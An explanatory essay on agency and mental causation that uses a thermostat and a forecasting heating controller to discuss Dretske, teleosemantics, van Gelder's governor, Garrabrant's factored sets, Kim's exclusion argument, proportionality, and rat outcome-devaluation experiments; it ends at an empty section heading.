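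For Dretske, this difference separates derived representation from belief. The strip represents the temperature, but its function comes from the engineer's purposes, whereas no one gave the rat's state its function. Dretske denies that reflexes fixed by natural selection count as acting on beliefs. A moth that dives when it hears a bat does so because of its genes, and what its hearing indicates played no part in how that particular moth was wired.

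### Whose decision turns on the heat

The LessWrong commenters who discussed Sam's fall reached a similar conclusion about the thermostat. Their test looks for a model of the problem and a weighing of values. One commenter argued that a thermostat doesn't model anything, because its designer modelled the problem and the gauge physically embodies that model. Another replied that turning on the heat must then be a decision, but the designer's. The householder chose the set-point, so the values are hers, and she and the designer seem to be making a joint decision. He thought this was an odd way to talk, "but not a fatally odd way".

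It is odd because the engineer may have died years ago, and the householder may be asleep when the heater comes on at three in the morning. The engineer decided that the heater should come on whenever the strip was cool enough, and the householder decided how cool that was, but neither decided that it should come on at that moment. Dretske's distinction describes this better. Both decisions are structuring causes, and the cold night air is the triggering cause. Both decisions are also plainly cases of intentional causation. The engineer's and householder's representations of a warm room explain why cold air leads to heating in this house, but nobody needs to be thinking about the room when the heater comes on.

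This leaves open whether the link from strip to heater is also intentional causation. On Dretske's account, the strip represents the temperature, and it switches the heater because an engineer noticed what it indicates. The link counts as intentional causation if a representation can have a function derived from its designer, but not if the function has to come from the system's own history.

### What the function settles

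Stich doubts that functions can determine exactly what a state represents. The trained rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich sees no way to decide whether the state's function is to indicate the light, the Rat Chow or the food. The problem also arises in the wild. Some birds learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies, and where harmless viceroys mimic them, the bird's inner state can indicate only "monarch or viceroy". If viceroys become gradually rarer across a region, there is no definite point at which the state begins to mean "monarch", so it is unclear whether a bird that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

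The thermostat has a version of this problem, because the strip's shape indicates the strip's own temperature even more reliably than the room's. If its function is to indicate its own temperature, then a strip with ice against it is correct. We say it is wrong because the engineer wanted to control the room's temperature. Oddly, the content of a derived representation is then clearer than the content of the rat's, since we can ask the engineer what the strip is for.

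*Explaining Behavior* is an early example of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but points towards a better theory. Ruth Millikan, another leading defender of teleosemantics, focused on whatever uses the representation. Her example in "Biosemantics" (1989) is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. In the thermostat, the heater uses the state of the contacts. Running the heater serves its purpose only if the room is too cold, so closed contacts mean that the room is too cold. This gives a definite answer without requiring the contacts to be perfectly reliable,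 but the heater's purpose still comes from the engineer.

Ludwig raises a different objection. On Dretske's account, "the strip represents the temperature" means that the strip came to control something because it indicated the temperature. So if we say that the strip controls the heater because it represents the temperature, our explanation includes the fact we wanted to explain. The engineer gave the strip control of the heater because it already indicated the temperature, at a time when it had no function and represented nothing.

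Someone could reply that the strip's content at least points us towards the real explanation. Ludwig answers that we could just as well mention what the strip used to indicate and leave out representation. He also has two worries about applying the account to people. First, if someone had come into existence five minutes ago, she would have no learning history, but we would still explain her behaviour by her reasons. Second, a belief doesn't have one characteristic effect. Someone who believes you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. The bimetallic strip works only one switch, so Dretske's account, though meant for people, suits the thermostat better.

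*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another common complaint, that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement but not what the state's content contributes on each particular occasion.

### Ramsey's firing pin and Watt's governor

William Ramsey thinks that calling such states representations adds nothing. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks what a state must do in a system to be a representation rather than just another link in a causal chain. He argues that detectors don't pass this test. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves forward and sets off the cartridge. The pin reliably moves when the trigger is pulled, and the gunmaker put it there for that reason, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger, because it is only a relay. Ramsey would say the same of the strip, which passes on the effect of the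 cold to the heater.

Unlike the firing pin, the strip bends further the warmer it gets, so its shapes correspond in an orderly way to a range of temperatures. The dial depends on this. A metal that warmed up without changing shape would be useless in a thermostat, however reliably its temperature followed the room's. Ramsey accepts that a system can use an inner structure as a model or map of something else, and the strip is arguably a one-dimensional map. But the heater responds only to whether the contacts are touching, so at any given moment it uses very little of this map. The forecasting controller has a much better claim to representation, since it runs a model of the house to work out what will happen to it.

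Tim van Gelder used the steam-engine governor to argue that a controller can work without representing anything. In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), he first imagines a governor that measures the engine's speed, compares the result with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. James Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a ball at the end. When the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve. Van Gelder describes their motion with the equation

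d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gears, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r represents friction. When the engine runs steadily, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Half-metre arms settle at about 60° when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 69° when it makes 70.

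Van Gelder points out that the angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled, which counts against saying that the angle represents the speed. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 60 to 70 turns a minute, the arms are still at 60° for a moment and have to swing up. As they rise, they close the valve, which slows the engine, which in turn affects the arms. The arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and van Gelder thinks the equations describe this relationship more exactly than any talk of representation.

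William Bechtel disagreed in "Representations and Cognitive Explanations" (1998). The valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt needed something to put the speed into a form the valve could use. The angle of the arms does this, and Bechtel concludes that it stands in for the speed. On this view, the lag that troubles van Gelder is a brief error.

The lag doesn't settle whether the angle represents the speed, because it is an error only if the angle is supposed to match the speed. Bechtel argues more convincingly that the governor includes the arms because of how they vary with the speed. Dretske gives the same kind of reason for saying that the strip represents the temperature. But a trigger can't strike a cartridge directly either, and the firing pin solves that problem in much the same way. Anyone who relies on Bechtel's argument has to explain why the pin isn't a representation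 too.

### Agency that needs no representation

If van Gelder is right about the governor, some animals and some human actions may also do without representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such proposals, the most modest of which concerns organisms like bacteria. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues define a minimal agent as a unified system, distinct from its surroundings, that does something itself in accordance with a goal. A bacterium's goal is to go on existing. The thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent on this definition either, because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

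Other philosophers extend the idea to skilled human behaviour, such as driving a car or improvising jazz. They argue that representing every detail of such a task would be slow and cumbersome, and that a skilled person responds directly to the situation. Defenders of the standard theory of action reply that representations needn't be conscious, and that automatic routines for movement can handle much of the detail. The driver also intends to get somewhere, and it is hard to explain her journey without mentioning that intention.

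Planning is a serious difficulty for the most radical proposal, that no agency requires representation. Someone saving for retirement is responding to a situation decades away, which cannot act on her senses now. In a debate on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, one participant argues that even if simple robots manage without representations, nothing of great interest follows about the central cases of cognition. Another adds that the robots are relevant only if they have cognitive capacities. Watt's governor controls an engine, but we may likewise learn little from it about how people plan.

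### More than covariation

The bimetallic strip fares quite differently on the main accounts.

| Account | What a state needs besides varying with the temperature | Does the strip represent? |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A place in the simplest set of beliefs and goals that accounts for the machine's behaviour | Yes |
| Dennett | A role in regulating a system that we can predict from the intentional stance | Yes, minimally |
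| Bennett | Varied behaviour that only beliefs and wants can unify | No |
| Searle | Original intentionality | Only "as if" |
| Dretske | The function of indicating the temperature | Yes, but the function is the engineer's |
| Millikan | A user whose response succeeds only if the room is cold | Yes, but the purpose is the engineer's |
| Ramsey | A job as a stand-in, and not merely as a relay | No |

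The requirement that the system use the state rules out the railing. It is harder to show that the thermostat can be in error, because we can call its strip wrong only if we have a standard for what the strip ought to do. Bennett gets his standard from the animal's other behaviour. If a frog snaps at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, its surroundings resemble ones in which snapping would have brought it food, so we can explain the snap by a false belief. The thermostat has so little other behaviour that we usually judge it by what its maker meant it to do.

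The hardest test is whether a state can still function when what it represents is absent. A person searching a drawer for a key she lost years ago passes, since no key is acting on her. The thermostat's strip fails because it always responds to whatever is warming or cooling it now. Ice can make its reading of the room wrong, but the strip is still responding to the ice, and it can't register that tomorrow will be cold.

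The contact is the part of the thermostat that most resembles a represented goal. When an open window holds the room at 15 °C, the contact stays in the position for 20 °C and keeps the heater running, although nothing in the room is at 20 °C. But the thermostat can use the contact only to stop the strip. The forecasting controller can calculate that one schedule would bring the room to 23 °C and another to 18 °C, and then choose neither, so it uses states that stand for temperatures the room may never reach.

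## How an abstract representation can be a cause

Suppose the forecasting controller starts the heater at five o'clock because the room will then reach 20 °C by seven. The temperature at seven seems to explain the action, even though the action comes first. In 2021 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote that his best short definition of agency is time travel, meaning that an agent is a mechanism through which the future can affect the past.

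He didn't mean that anything literally travels backwards. An agent has an abstract model of what an action will lead to, and the causes come in this order:

model of the consequence → action → consequence.

The model is abstract because it leaves out most of what will happen. The controller forecasts the temperature at seven o'clock but not the position of each air molecule.

### A coarse copy of the future

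Garrabrant found this order hard to express in a causal graph, the standard diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and may not form a loop. In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan shows how a loop could arise in the game of Go. A player's prediction leads to her move, which leads to what happens next. If her prediction is an abstraction of what happens next, it seems we should also draw an arrow from what happens to the prediction, which closes the loop. Garrabrant answers that many such loops come from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it.

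Treating the abstract and detailed versions as separate variables creates another difficulty. Let X be the room's complete temperature record for the evening, and let Y be whether the room is at 20 °C or above at seven. X determines Y, so the natural arrow runs from X to Y, but Garrabrant wants Y, the abstract version, to come first. If we draw the arrow from Y to X instead, we can still add a second copy of Y, called Y′, after X. Y and Y′ always have the same value, so it is unclear what stops us from swapping them. The part of the theory that Garrabrant values most, which infers causal order from statistical data, does not allow variables that determine one another in this way.

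He therefore gave up graphs for what he calls finite factored sets. These start from a set of possible situations and some independent questions whose answers together pick out exactly one situation, much as two coordinates pick out a point on a plane. The history of a variable is the smallest set of questions whose answers settle its value. One variable is no later than another if its history is part of the other's. Any answers that settle X also settle Y, so

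if Y = f(X), then history(Y) ⊆ history(X).

A coarse description of something is therefore never later than a detailed one. This is the order Garrabrant wanted, but it applies to the controller only if the forecast is a coarse version of what happens. Filan points out that guesses can be wrong, so a forecast isn't a function of the actual outcome. Garrabrant agrees, but thinks we can often treat the forecast as one in a simplified model.

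A commenter on LessWrong made a stronger objection to the talk of time travel. When a thermostat heats a room, an open window affects the consequence but not the action. The same is true of a person who plans ahead without knowing that the window is open. Her present idea of the consequence causes her action, and she gets that idea from what she already knows.

Two interventions support the commenter. If we open the window without telling her, the later temperature changes but her action stays the same. If we leave the window shut and convince her that the heater is broken, her action changes, although turning the knob would have worked. Both results are consistent with Garrabrant's own order of causes, in which the model comes first. The forecast and the later temperature often match, but they are separate variables, so an ordinary graph can contain both without a loop. The difficulty he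 raises is more serious when the match can't fail, as when the predictor in Newcomb's puzzle runs an exact copy of someone's reasoning.

### The exclusion argument

If her present idea of a warm room causes her to turn the knob, it has to do so through her brain and muscles. These seem able to turn the knob without any help from the idea. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument, which in a simplified form runs as follows:

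1. Her idea is not identical to the brain state that realises it, because other brain states could realise the same idea.
2. Her idea supervenes on her physical state, which means that her ideas can't differ unless something physical differs too.
3. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, it is plausibly the brain state that realises her idea.
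4. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So her idea doesn't cause her hand to turn the knob.

The fourth premise is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a simpler version, that no event has more than one sufficient cause. One apparent exception is a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. But either soldier could have fired without the other, whereas the brain state that realises her idea can't occur without the idea.

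The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that if people's deliberations and decisions don't cause what their bodies do, people seem to be little more than passive observers of their own behaviour. There would also be no intentional causation from mind to world.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to deny the first premise and identify the idea with the brain state. The idea then has whatever effects the brain state has, but it is hard to explain how someone with a differently organised brain could have the same idea. Denying the third premise would mean that minds affect matter in ways that physical causes can't account for. The remaining option is to deny the exclusion principle.

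### Red, scarlet and "below 20 °C"

In Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, and anything scarlet is red, so the exclusion principle implies that its redness did not cause the peck. Yet the redness seems to be the cause, rather than the particular shade. As Woodward explains in *Proportionality* (2021), saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet leaves out that she would have pecked at other shades of red. It would also be wrong to say that she pecked because the target was coloured, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little.

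In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. A program used these recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Average firing rates encoded the monkey's intention, and very different firing sequences can produce the same average. An exact firing sequence is therefore one of many ways to encode an intention, just as scarlet is one of many shades of red.

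List and Menzies express proportionality as two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

F is present □→ G is present, and

F is absent □→ G is absent.

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". Such a statement is true if the second part holds in every situation that is most similar to the actual one among those where the first part holds. List and Menzies count slight variations on the actual situation as being just as similar to it as it is to itself. Otherwise the first condition would be true whenever F and G both in fact occurred, and it would never rule out a cause for being too vague.

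Suppose the room is at 17 °C and the heater is on. For simplicity, suppose also that the thermostat switches at exactly 20 °C and that the similar situations cover the ordinary range of room temperatures.

| Proposed cause of the heater's running | If it were present, would the heater be on? | If it were absent, would the heater be off? |
|---|---|---|
| The room is below 20 °C | Yes | Yes |
| The room is at exactly 17 °C | Yes | No, because the heater also runs at 16 °C |
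| The air molecules are in exactly this arrangement | Yes | No, because the heater also runs with other arrangements at 17 °C |
| The room is below 25 °C | No, because the heater is off at 22 °C | Yes |

Given the rest of the set-up, the exact arrangement of the molecules is sufficient to keep the heater on. But the heater would still be running if one molecule had been a millimetre to the left. On this account, the heater runs because the room is below 20 °C, and the exact arrangement isn't a cause.

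The conditions can also pick out a property that depends on the past. An actual thermostat that switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C may be on or off at 20 °C, depending on whether the room has cooled to 19.5 °C since it last reached 20.5 °C.

List and Menzies use the term "downwards exclusion" for cases where the abstract property rules out the detailed one as a cause. The detailed property can also rule out the abstract one. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson targets, a target's being crimson would cause her to peck and its being red would not. So the conditions don't guarantee that mental states are causes, and whether they are depends on how each system works.

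### Objections to the proportionality reply

Kim would reply that causation is stronger than this, because a cause must produce its effect. List and Menzies object that neither he nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose conception he adopts, explains what production is. If it just means that the cause is sufficient for the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would count as causing him not to become pregnant, even though the pill makes no difference. If production instead requires a transfer of energy, it rules out causes like the opening of a thermostat's contact.

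Still, nerve impulses make muscles contract by a continuous physical process, and her idea may add nothing to this process, as Kim can insist. But when we ask whether she turned the knob because of what she thought, we want to know whether a different thought would have led to a different movement. We couldn't learn this from a complete description of the process alone.

The conditions may also be too strict. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a variable Y that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because an X of 22 would have had the same effect. It would be just as odd to deny that a temperature of exactly 17 °C caused the heater to run.

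Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it describes a dependence that doesn't exist, as when someone says that Sophie pecks at any coloured target. The claim about scarlet is less faulty because it only omits a dependence that does exist. On Woodward's version, the exact arrangement of molecules can also be a cause, though citing it is less informative. This undermines List and Menzies's claim that the abstract cause excludes the detailed one, but it doesn't support Kim's conclusion, since a person's brain state and idea can both be causes. Kim's conclusion would have more support if Thomas Bontly were right that proportionality is only a convention about what is helpful to say, because the idea might then be helpful to mention without causing anything.

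Another problem is that the results depend on which situations count as most similar. The exact arrangement of molecules fails to make a difference because we assume that, without it, the room would probably have been just as cold. List and Menzies acknowledge this kind of assumption, and prove that a mental state M and the brain state N that realises it can both make a difference to a movement B. This happens if M makes a difference to B, but B is absent from all the most similar situations in which something other than N realises M.

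They think we rarely accept causal claims as delicate as that. A shot fired at point-blank range would still have killed the victim if circumstances had been slightly different. By contrast, the philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The rival candidate takes a job in another city and meets her future husband there, and one of their descendants eventually dies. That descendant would never have existed without the letter, but few people would say the letter caused the death, because many small changes would have broken the connection.

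This is good evidence about how people judge causes. The assumption also seems reasonable for the thermostat, since moving one molecule is a much smaller change than warming the whole room by three degrees. For a brain, we would have to find out whether small changes in firing leave the movement unchanged. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two further objections to List and Menzies's account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work. He questions whether they have shown that the exclusion principle fails for causes that make a difference.

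Yablo's own version has an additional problem. He thought that mental states are related to brain states as red is to scarlet, but *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that they can't be. For example, specific shades of a colour must exclude one another, so no surface can be both scarlet and crimson all over, and the article denies that the relation between mental and physical states meets this requirement. List and Menzies avoid the problem because they assume only that mental states supervene on brain states.

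There may also be mental causes that aren't proportional to their effects. Suppose that the person at the heater is irritated and jerks the knob, but that most other brain states realising the same irritation would have led to a smooth turn. Her irritation fails the first condition, although it would be natural to say it made her jerk the knob. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that counterexamples of this general kind threaten any account on which mental states and brain states compete to be the cause. He prefers accounts without this competition, and Woodward's graded version of proportionality seems easier to combine with them.

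### The soprano's words

Being below 20 °C is an abstract property of a room, but it doesn't represent anything, so the thermostat shows at most that abstract properties can be causes. Showing that the content of a representation can also be a cause requires a separate argument. In Andersen's experiment, the average firing rates may well satisfy the two conditions as fully as the monkey's intention does, so a sceptic can say that the firing rates moved the monkey's arm and that what they represented was irrelevant.

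Fred Dretske illustrated the sceptic's point in *Explaining Behavior* with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass would have shattered even if her words had meant something else or nothing. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses a similar example in which a shop assistant accepts a genuine $20 bill because of how it looks, and would have accepted a good forgery too. Likewise, a physically identical brain state without the content would apparently move the same muscles.

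Dretske accepts this about any single occasion but replies that content is still a structuring cause. The philosopher Colin Allen adds that a forgery works only because most banknotes are genuine. If forgeries flooded the market, shops might stop accepting any notes. Similarly, a brain state might have its usual effect on one occasion without its content, even if states of that type would not have that effect had none of them ever had content. Allen's point, like Dretske's reply, leaves open whether content contributes anything on a particular occasion.

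Lalor thinks Dretske and Allen have conceded too much. His example is a man who wants briquets for his grill and doesn't know that they are compressed coal dust. The man finds a dealer and relies on him to supply the right thing. In a community that used the word "briquets" for blocks made of something else, a man with an identical brain would want that other substance, and would presumably come home with it. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of a desire depend partly on the person's surroundings, so a brain state can't have them by itself.

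Surroundings affect how we describe what someone does. Two women may make exactly the same movements while one is running away from a rhino and the other is running in an Olympic race. But the two men in Lalor's example also turn the pages of the phone book in exactly the same way, and the dealers' stock seems to explain why they bring home different things. A sceptic could accept everything Lalor says about them and still doubt that the content of a desire ever causes anyone's fingers to move.

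### Changing the content

The comparison with the banknote suggests an experiment in which we remove a brain state's content, keep the brain physically the same, and see whether the person moves differently. If content depends only on the present state of the brain, this is impossible, because removing the content would require changing the brain. If content also depends on history or surroundings, the experiment might be possible, but an unchanged brain would send the same signals to the muscles.

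Content may have an effect even if it can't be changed separately from whatever carries it. A room's temperature affects a thermostat, even though nobody can change the temperature without changing the position or motion of some molecules. A fair experiment would vary the content and its carrier as independently as possible.

When a soprano's singing breaks a glass, the effect depends on the sound rather than the words. The glass would still break if she sang different words at the same pitch and volume, but it would probably survive if she sang the same words an octave lower.

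The opposite is true of the person at the heater. Suppose she is about to turn the knob when someone hands her a note saying "The heater is not working". She leaves the knob alone. If the note had said "now" instead of "not", a difference of one letter, she would have turned the knob. She would also have left it alone if someone had told her in French that the heater was broken, assuming she understands French, or had shown her the cut cable. The written note, the spoken French and the sight of the cable have almost nothing physical in common, but she learns from each of them that the heater is not working.

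These interventions change her beliefs through her senses. A more direct experiment would change the inner state itself, as researchers can do with some AI models, and test whether states with the same content have the same effect even when they are realised differently.

We can also give her a belief she has never had before, such as that someone has fitted the knob backwards. If her action depends on what she believes, she should turn the knob the other way on her first attempt. We can predict this change from the content of her new belief before anyone has seen it happen. Even if she does, that wouldn't prove that the movement was an intentional action, because changing what the frightened climber wanted would also have changed what his hand did.

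The bimetallic thermostat passes part of this test, since moving the contact from the 20 °C position to the 18 °C position changes the heating to match the dial. But only one position of the contact stands for 18 °C, so we can't change the carrier while keeping the content. Knowing that the thermostat is set to 18 °C lets us predict nothing about the heater that we couldn't predict from the contact's position. A forecasting controller, by contrast, could receive the same forecast by radio or from a keyboard, store it in different formats, and choose the same heating schedule each time. Describing what the controller's states represent captures a pattern that describing any one format would miss.

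A sceptic could still reply that only the formal properties of brain states have effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor once held this view, and added that natural processes have made those properties correspond to what the states mean. Formal properties are like the shapes of letters, which a machine could sort without knowing what the letters mean. On this view, the note, the French sentence and the cut cable all put her brain into states of the same form, and that form, rather than the meaning, keeps her hand off the knob. The experiments can't rule this out, because the form would change whenever the content did.

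If a state's form causes behavior, whether its content also contributes depends on what content is. Suppose a state means "the heater is broken" partly because of how it combines with a person's other beliefs and desires to guide her actions. Then having a form that works this way is part of having that content, so the two are not competing causes. If content instead depends entirely on the state's history, as Dretske's account suggests, the form causes the present behavior, and the content helps explain why a state of that form came to cause it.

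## Deliberate choice: comparing possible outcomes before acting

Suppose nobody is home on a winter afternoon and the house is at 15 °C. The forecasting controller can start the heating now or wait until the occupant comes back. It assigns a penalty of 2 to preheating, whether or not she returns, and a penalty of 5 to her returning to a cold house. If there is a 70% chance that she will return this evening, the average penalty for waiting is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. That is more than 2, so the controller preheats. If the chance is only 30%, the average penalty for waiting is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so it waits. It preheats whenever the chance of her return is above 2/5, or 40%.

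The room is at 15 °C in both cases, so a thermostat would do the same in both. It would heat the empty house if set to 20 °C and leave the house cold if set to 12 °C. The controller's behaviour depends on how likely a future event is.

The controller's representation of the outcome it avoids also affects what it does. If the occupant says she doesn't much mind the cold, the penalty for a cold return might drop from 5 to 2. At a 70% chance of return, the average penalty for waiting is now 1.4, so the heater stays off, even though the controller's forecast of what preheating would achieve hasn't changed. When the controller does preheat, its representation of a cold return helps to prevent one, so a representation used in a comparison can affect events without bringing about what it represents.

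### A comparison or a fixed rule

A much simpler device could match these results if an engineer wired it to preheat whenever the chance of return is above 40%. It would represent neither the cost of heating nor the discomfort of a cold house. But if the price of electricity doubled, preheating would cost 4 and be worthwhile only above 80%. At 70%, the controller would then wait, while the simpler device would preheat until somebody rewired it.

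The engineer could replace the rule with a table that lists the best action for each combination of price, weather and other variables, but ten variables with ten values each would require ten billion entries. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that such tables are practical only in simple environments. A system that chooses well in a wide range of situations must, in effect, predict what each action would lead to. This argument is about feasibility, and they accept that ordinary systems differ by degrees in how much they model.

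They also describe a classification with intermediate cases, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A thermostat follows fixed rules about its present input. A robot vacuum cleaner also follows fixed rules, but may keep a record of where it has been. A robot taxi might compare routes until it finds one that gets it there on time, and a more sophisticated taxi would score routes for time, cost and comfort and take the best. The forecasting controller is like the more sophisticated taxi.

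### Changing the value of an outcome

It is harder to tell whether an animal's action depends on a represented outcome, because nobody can read its program. Psychologists test this by making the outcome less attractive and seeing whether the animal still performs the action.

Adams and Dickinson (1981, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The rats then acquired an aversion to one of the foods after it was paired with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group.

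Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because it led to nothing. They seem to have learned separately that pressing produced a certain food and that this food was now bad, and then combined the two.

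This test, known as outcome devaluation, also meets a requirement that the thermostat's strip did not, which is that a representation should work when the thing it represents is absent. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) provides further evidence. Damage to the insular cortex, a brain area involved in taste, weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when no food was present during the test. The area may help a rat remember what a food is worth.

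Later experiments often give each rat two levers that earn different foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it, and then pressed less on the lever that had earned it. A general loss of appetite would have affected both levers. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives an index for such results:

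(presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / total presses.

A rat that pressed one lever 60 times and the other 20 times would score 0.5. If it pressed each lever 40 times, it would score 0, which would suggest habit.

Habits fail the test. *Stimulus control of habits* reports on rats that had learned to press one of two levers in response to one signal and the other in response to another. Rats that were then injected with lithium chloride ate far fewer of the sucrose pellets they had been working for. But when pressing produced no pellets, they pressed as much as rats that had received harmless salt solution, and they still chose the correct lever. They pressed less than the salt-solution rats only once pressing produced pellets again.

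A rat can show both patterns at the same time. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as much as before but visited the food tray less often. So learning about a food can influence one of a rat's movements and not another.

After devaluation, a rat may also perform an action less often without working out the action's consequences. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after drinking the solution, and the other eight six hours later. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed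 the second action less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often.

In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less often, but the second just as often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value a rat has learned by experiencing the outcome, whereas the second is influenced by a simpler learned response to signs of reward. If they are right, these rats had to taste the sugar and discover that they no longer liked it before this change could affect the first action.

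### Changing what the action does

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action in terms of its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a desire for the outcome and on a belief that the action produces the outcome. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing the link between the action and the outcome.

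Suppose that a rat has a 5% chance of receiving food in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter now adds a 5% chance of food in each second without a press. Food still follows some presses, but pressing no longer makes any difference:

P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

A rat that presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food should press less when food becomes just as likely without pressing. In an experiment of this kind that Hammond published in 1980, thirsty rats pressed much less for water after such a change.

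Chicks failed a stricter test. Wayne Hershberger made a food bowl move away from a chick at twice the speed the chick approached it, and move closer when the chick retreated. The chicks kept running after the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson took this as evidence that a chick's approach to food isn't based on a belief that approaching will get it the food. Critics could reply that approaching food has worked all the chick's life, so it may be reasonable for the chick not to give up the belief so quickly.

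A bimetallic thermostat seems to pass the first test, because turning down the dial stops the heater. But if someone connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it behaves like the chicks. Cold air closes the contacts, the air conditioner makes the room colder, and the contacts stay closed. The forecasting controller would fail in the same way unless it could revise its model of the house when its forecasts were wrong.

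### Model-based and model-free learning

Computer scientists have two methods for learning which action is best, and these correspond closely to goal-directed action and habit. In model-free learning, a program stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the value changes. In model-based learning, the program instead learns what each action leads to, and calculates an action's value when it needs it:

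value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × present value of the outcome.

Suppose that a food pellet is worth 1 and that training has brought the value of pressing to 1 under either method. An injection then lowers the pellet's value to −1. A model-based learner whose model includes this change calculates a value of −1 for pressing and stops without pressing again. A model-free learner still stores a value of 1. If α is 0.2 and presses produce nothing, this value falls to 0.8 after one press and 0.64 after two, exactly as it would have without the injection. If presses produce the unpleasant pellets again, the value falls to 0.6, then 0.28, then about 0.02, and becomes negative after the fourth press. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the rats' aversion likewise affected their pressing only when the pellets returned.

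Model-free learning needs little computation when an animal acts, which may explain why animals form habits in stable surroundings. Adams found in 1982 that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is less uncertain.

### Agency as modelling what one might do

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, treats this kind of modelling as the essence of agency. On this definition, agents can make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if they acted in one way or another. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents because members of a functional kind share what they do rather than what they are made of. Davoody Beni calls the ability "super-explanatory", meaning that this single property explains why agents share many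 others.

The forecasting controller meets the definition and the bimetallic thermostat doesn't. But the definition also needs to require that the models influence the action. A controller could forecast the result of every heating schedule and then pick one at random. It would still make counterfactual models of its actions' outcomes, but they wouldn't affect what it did. The online post *refinement of active inference agency ontology* quotes an abstract that describes some agents as modelling the consequences of their actions, then gives a separate account of intentional behaviour, in which a preferred endpoint or goal drives the agent.

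What counts as a model also matters. Davoody Beni's article belongs to work on the free energy principle, the theory that living things persist by keeping what they sense close to what they expect. Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* describes three interpretations of the theory, each with a different account of agency. In the first, organisms infer hidden causes. In the second, they regulate themselves, in the tradition of cybernetics. In the third, they respond to opportunities for action. If regulating something were enough for having a model of it, the definition might include the thermostat after all.

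### Why deliberation needs copies

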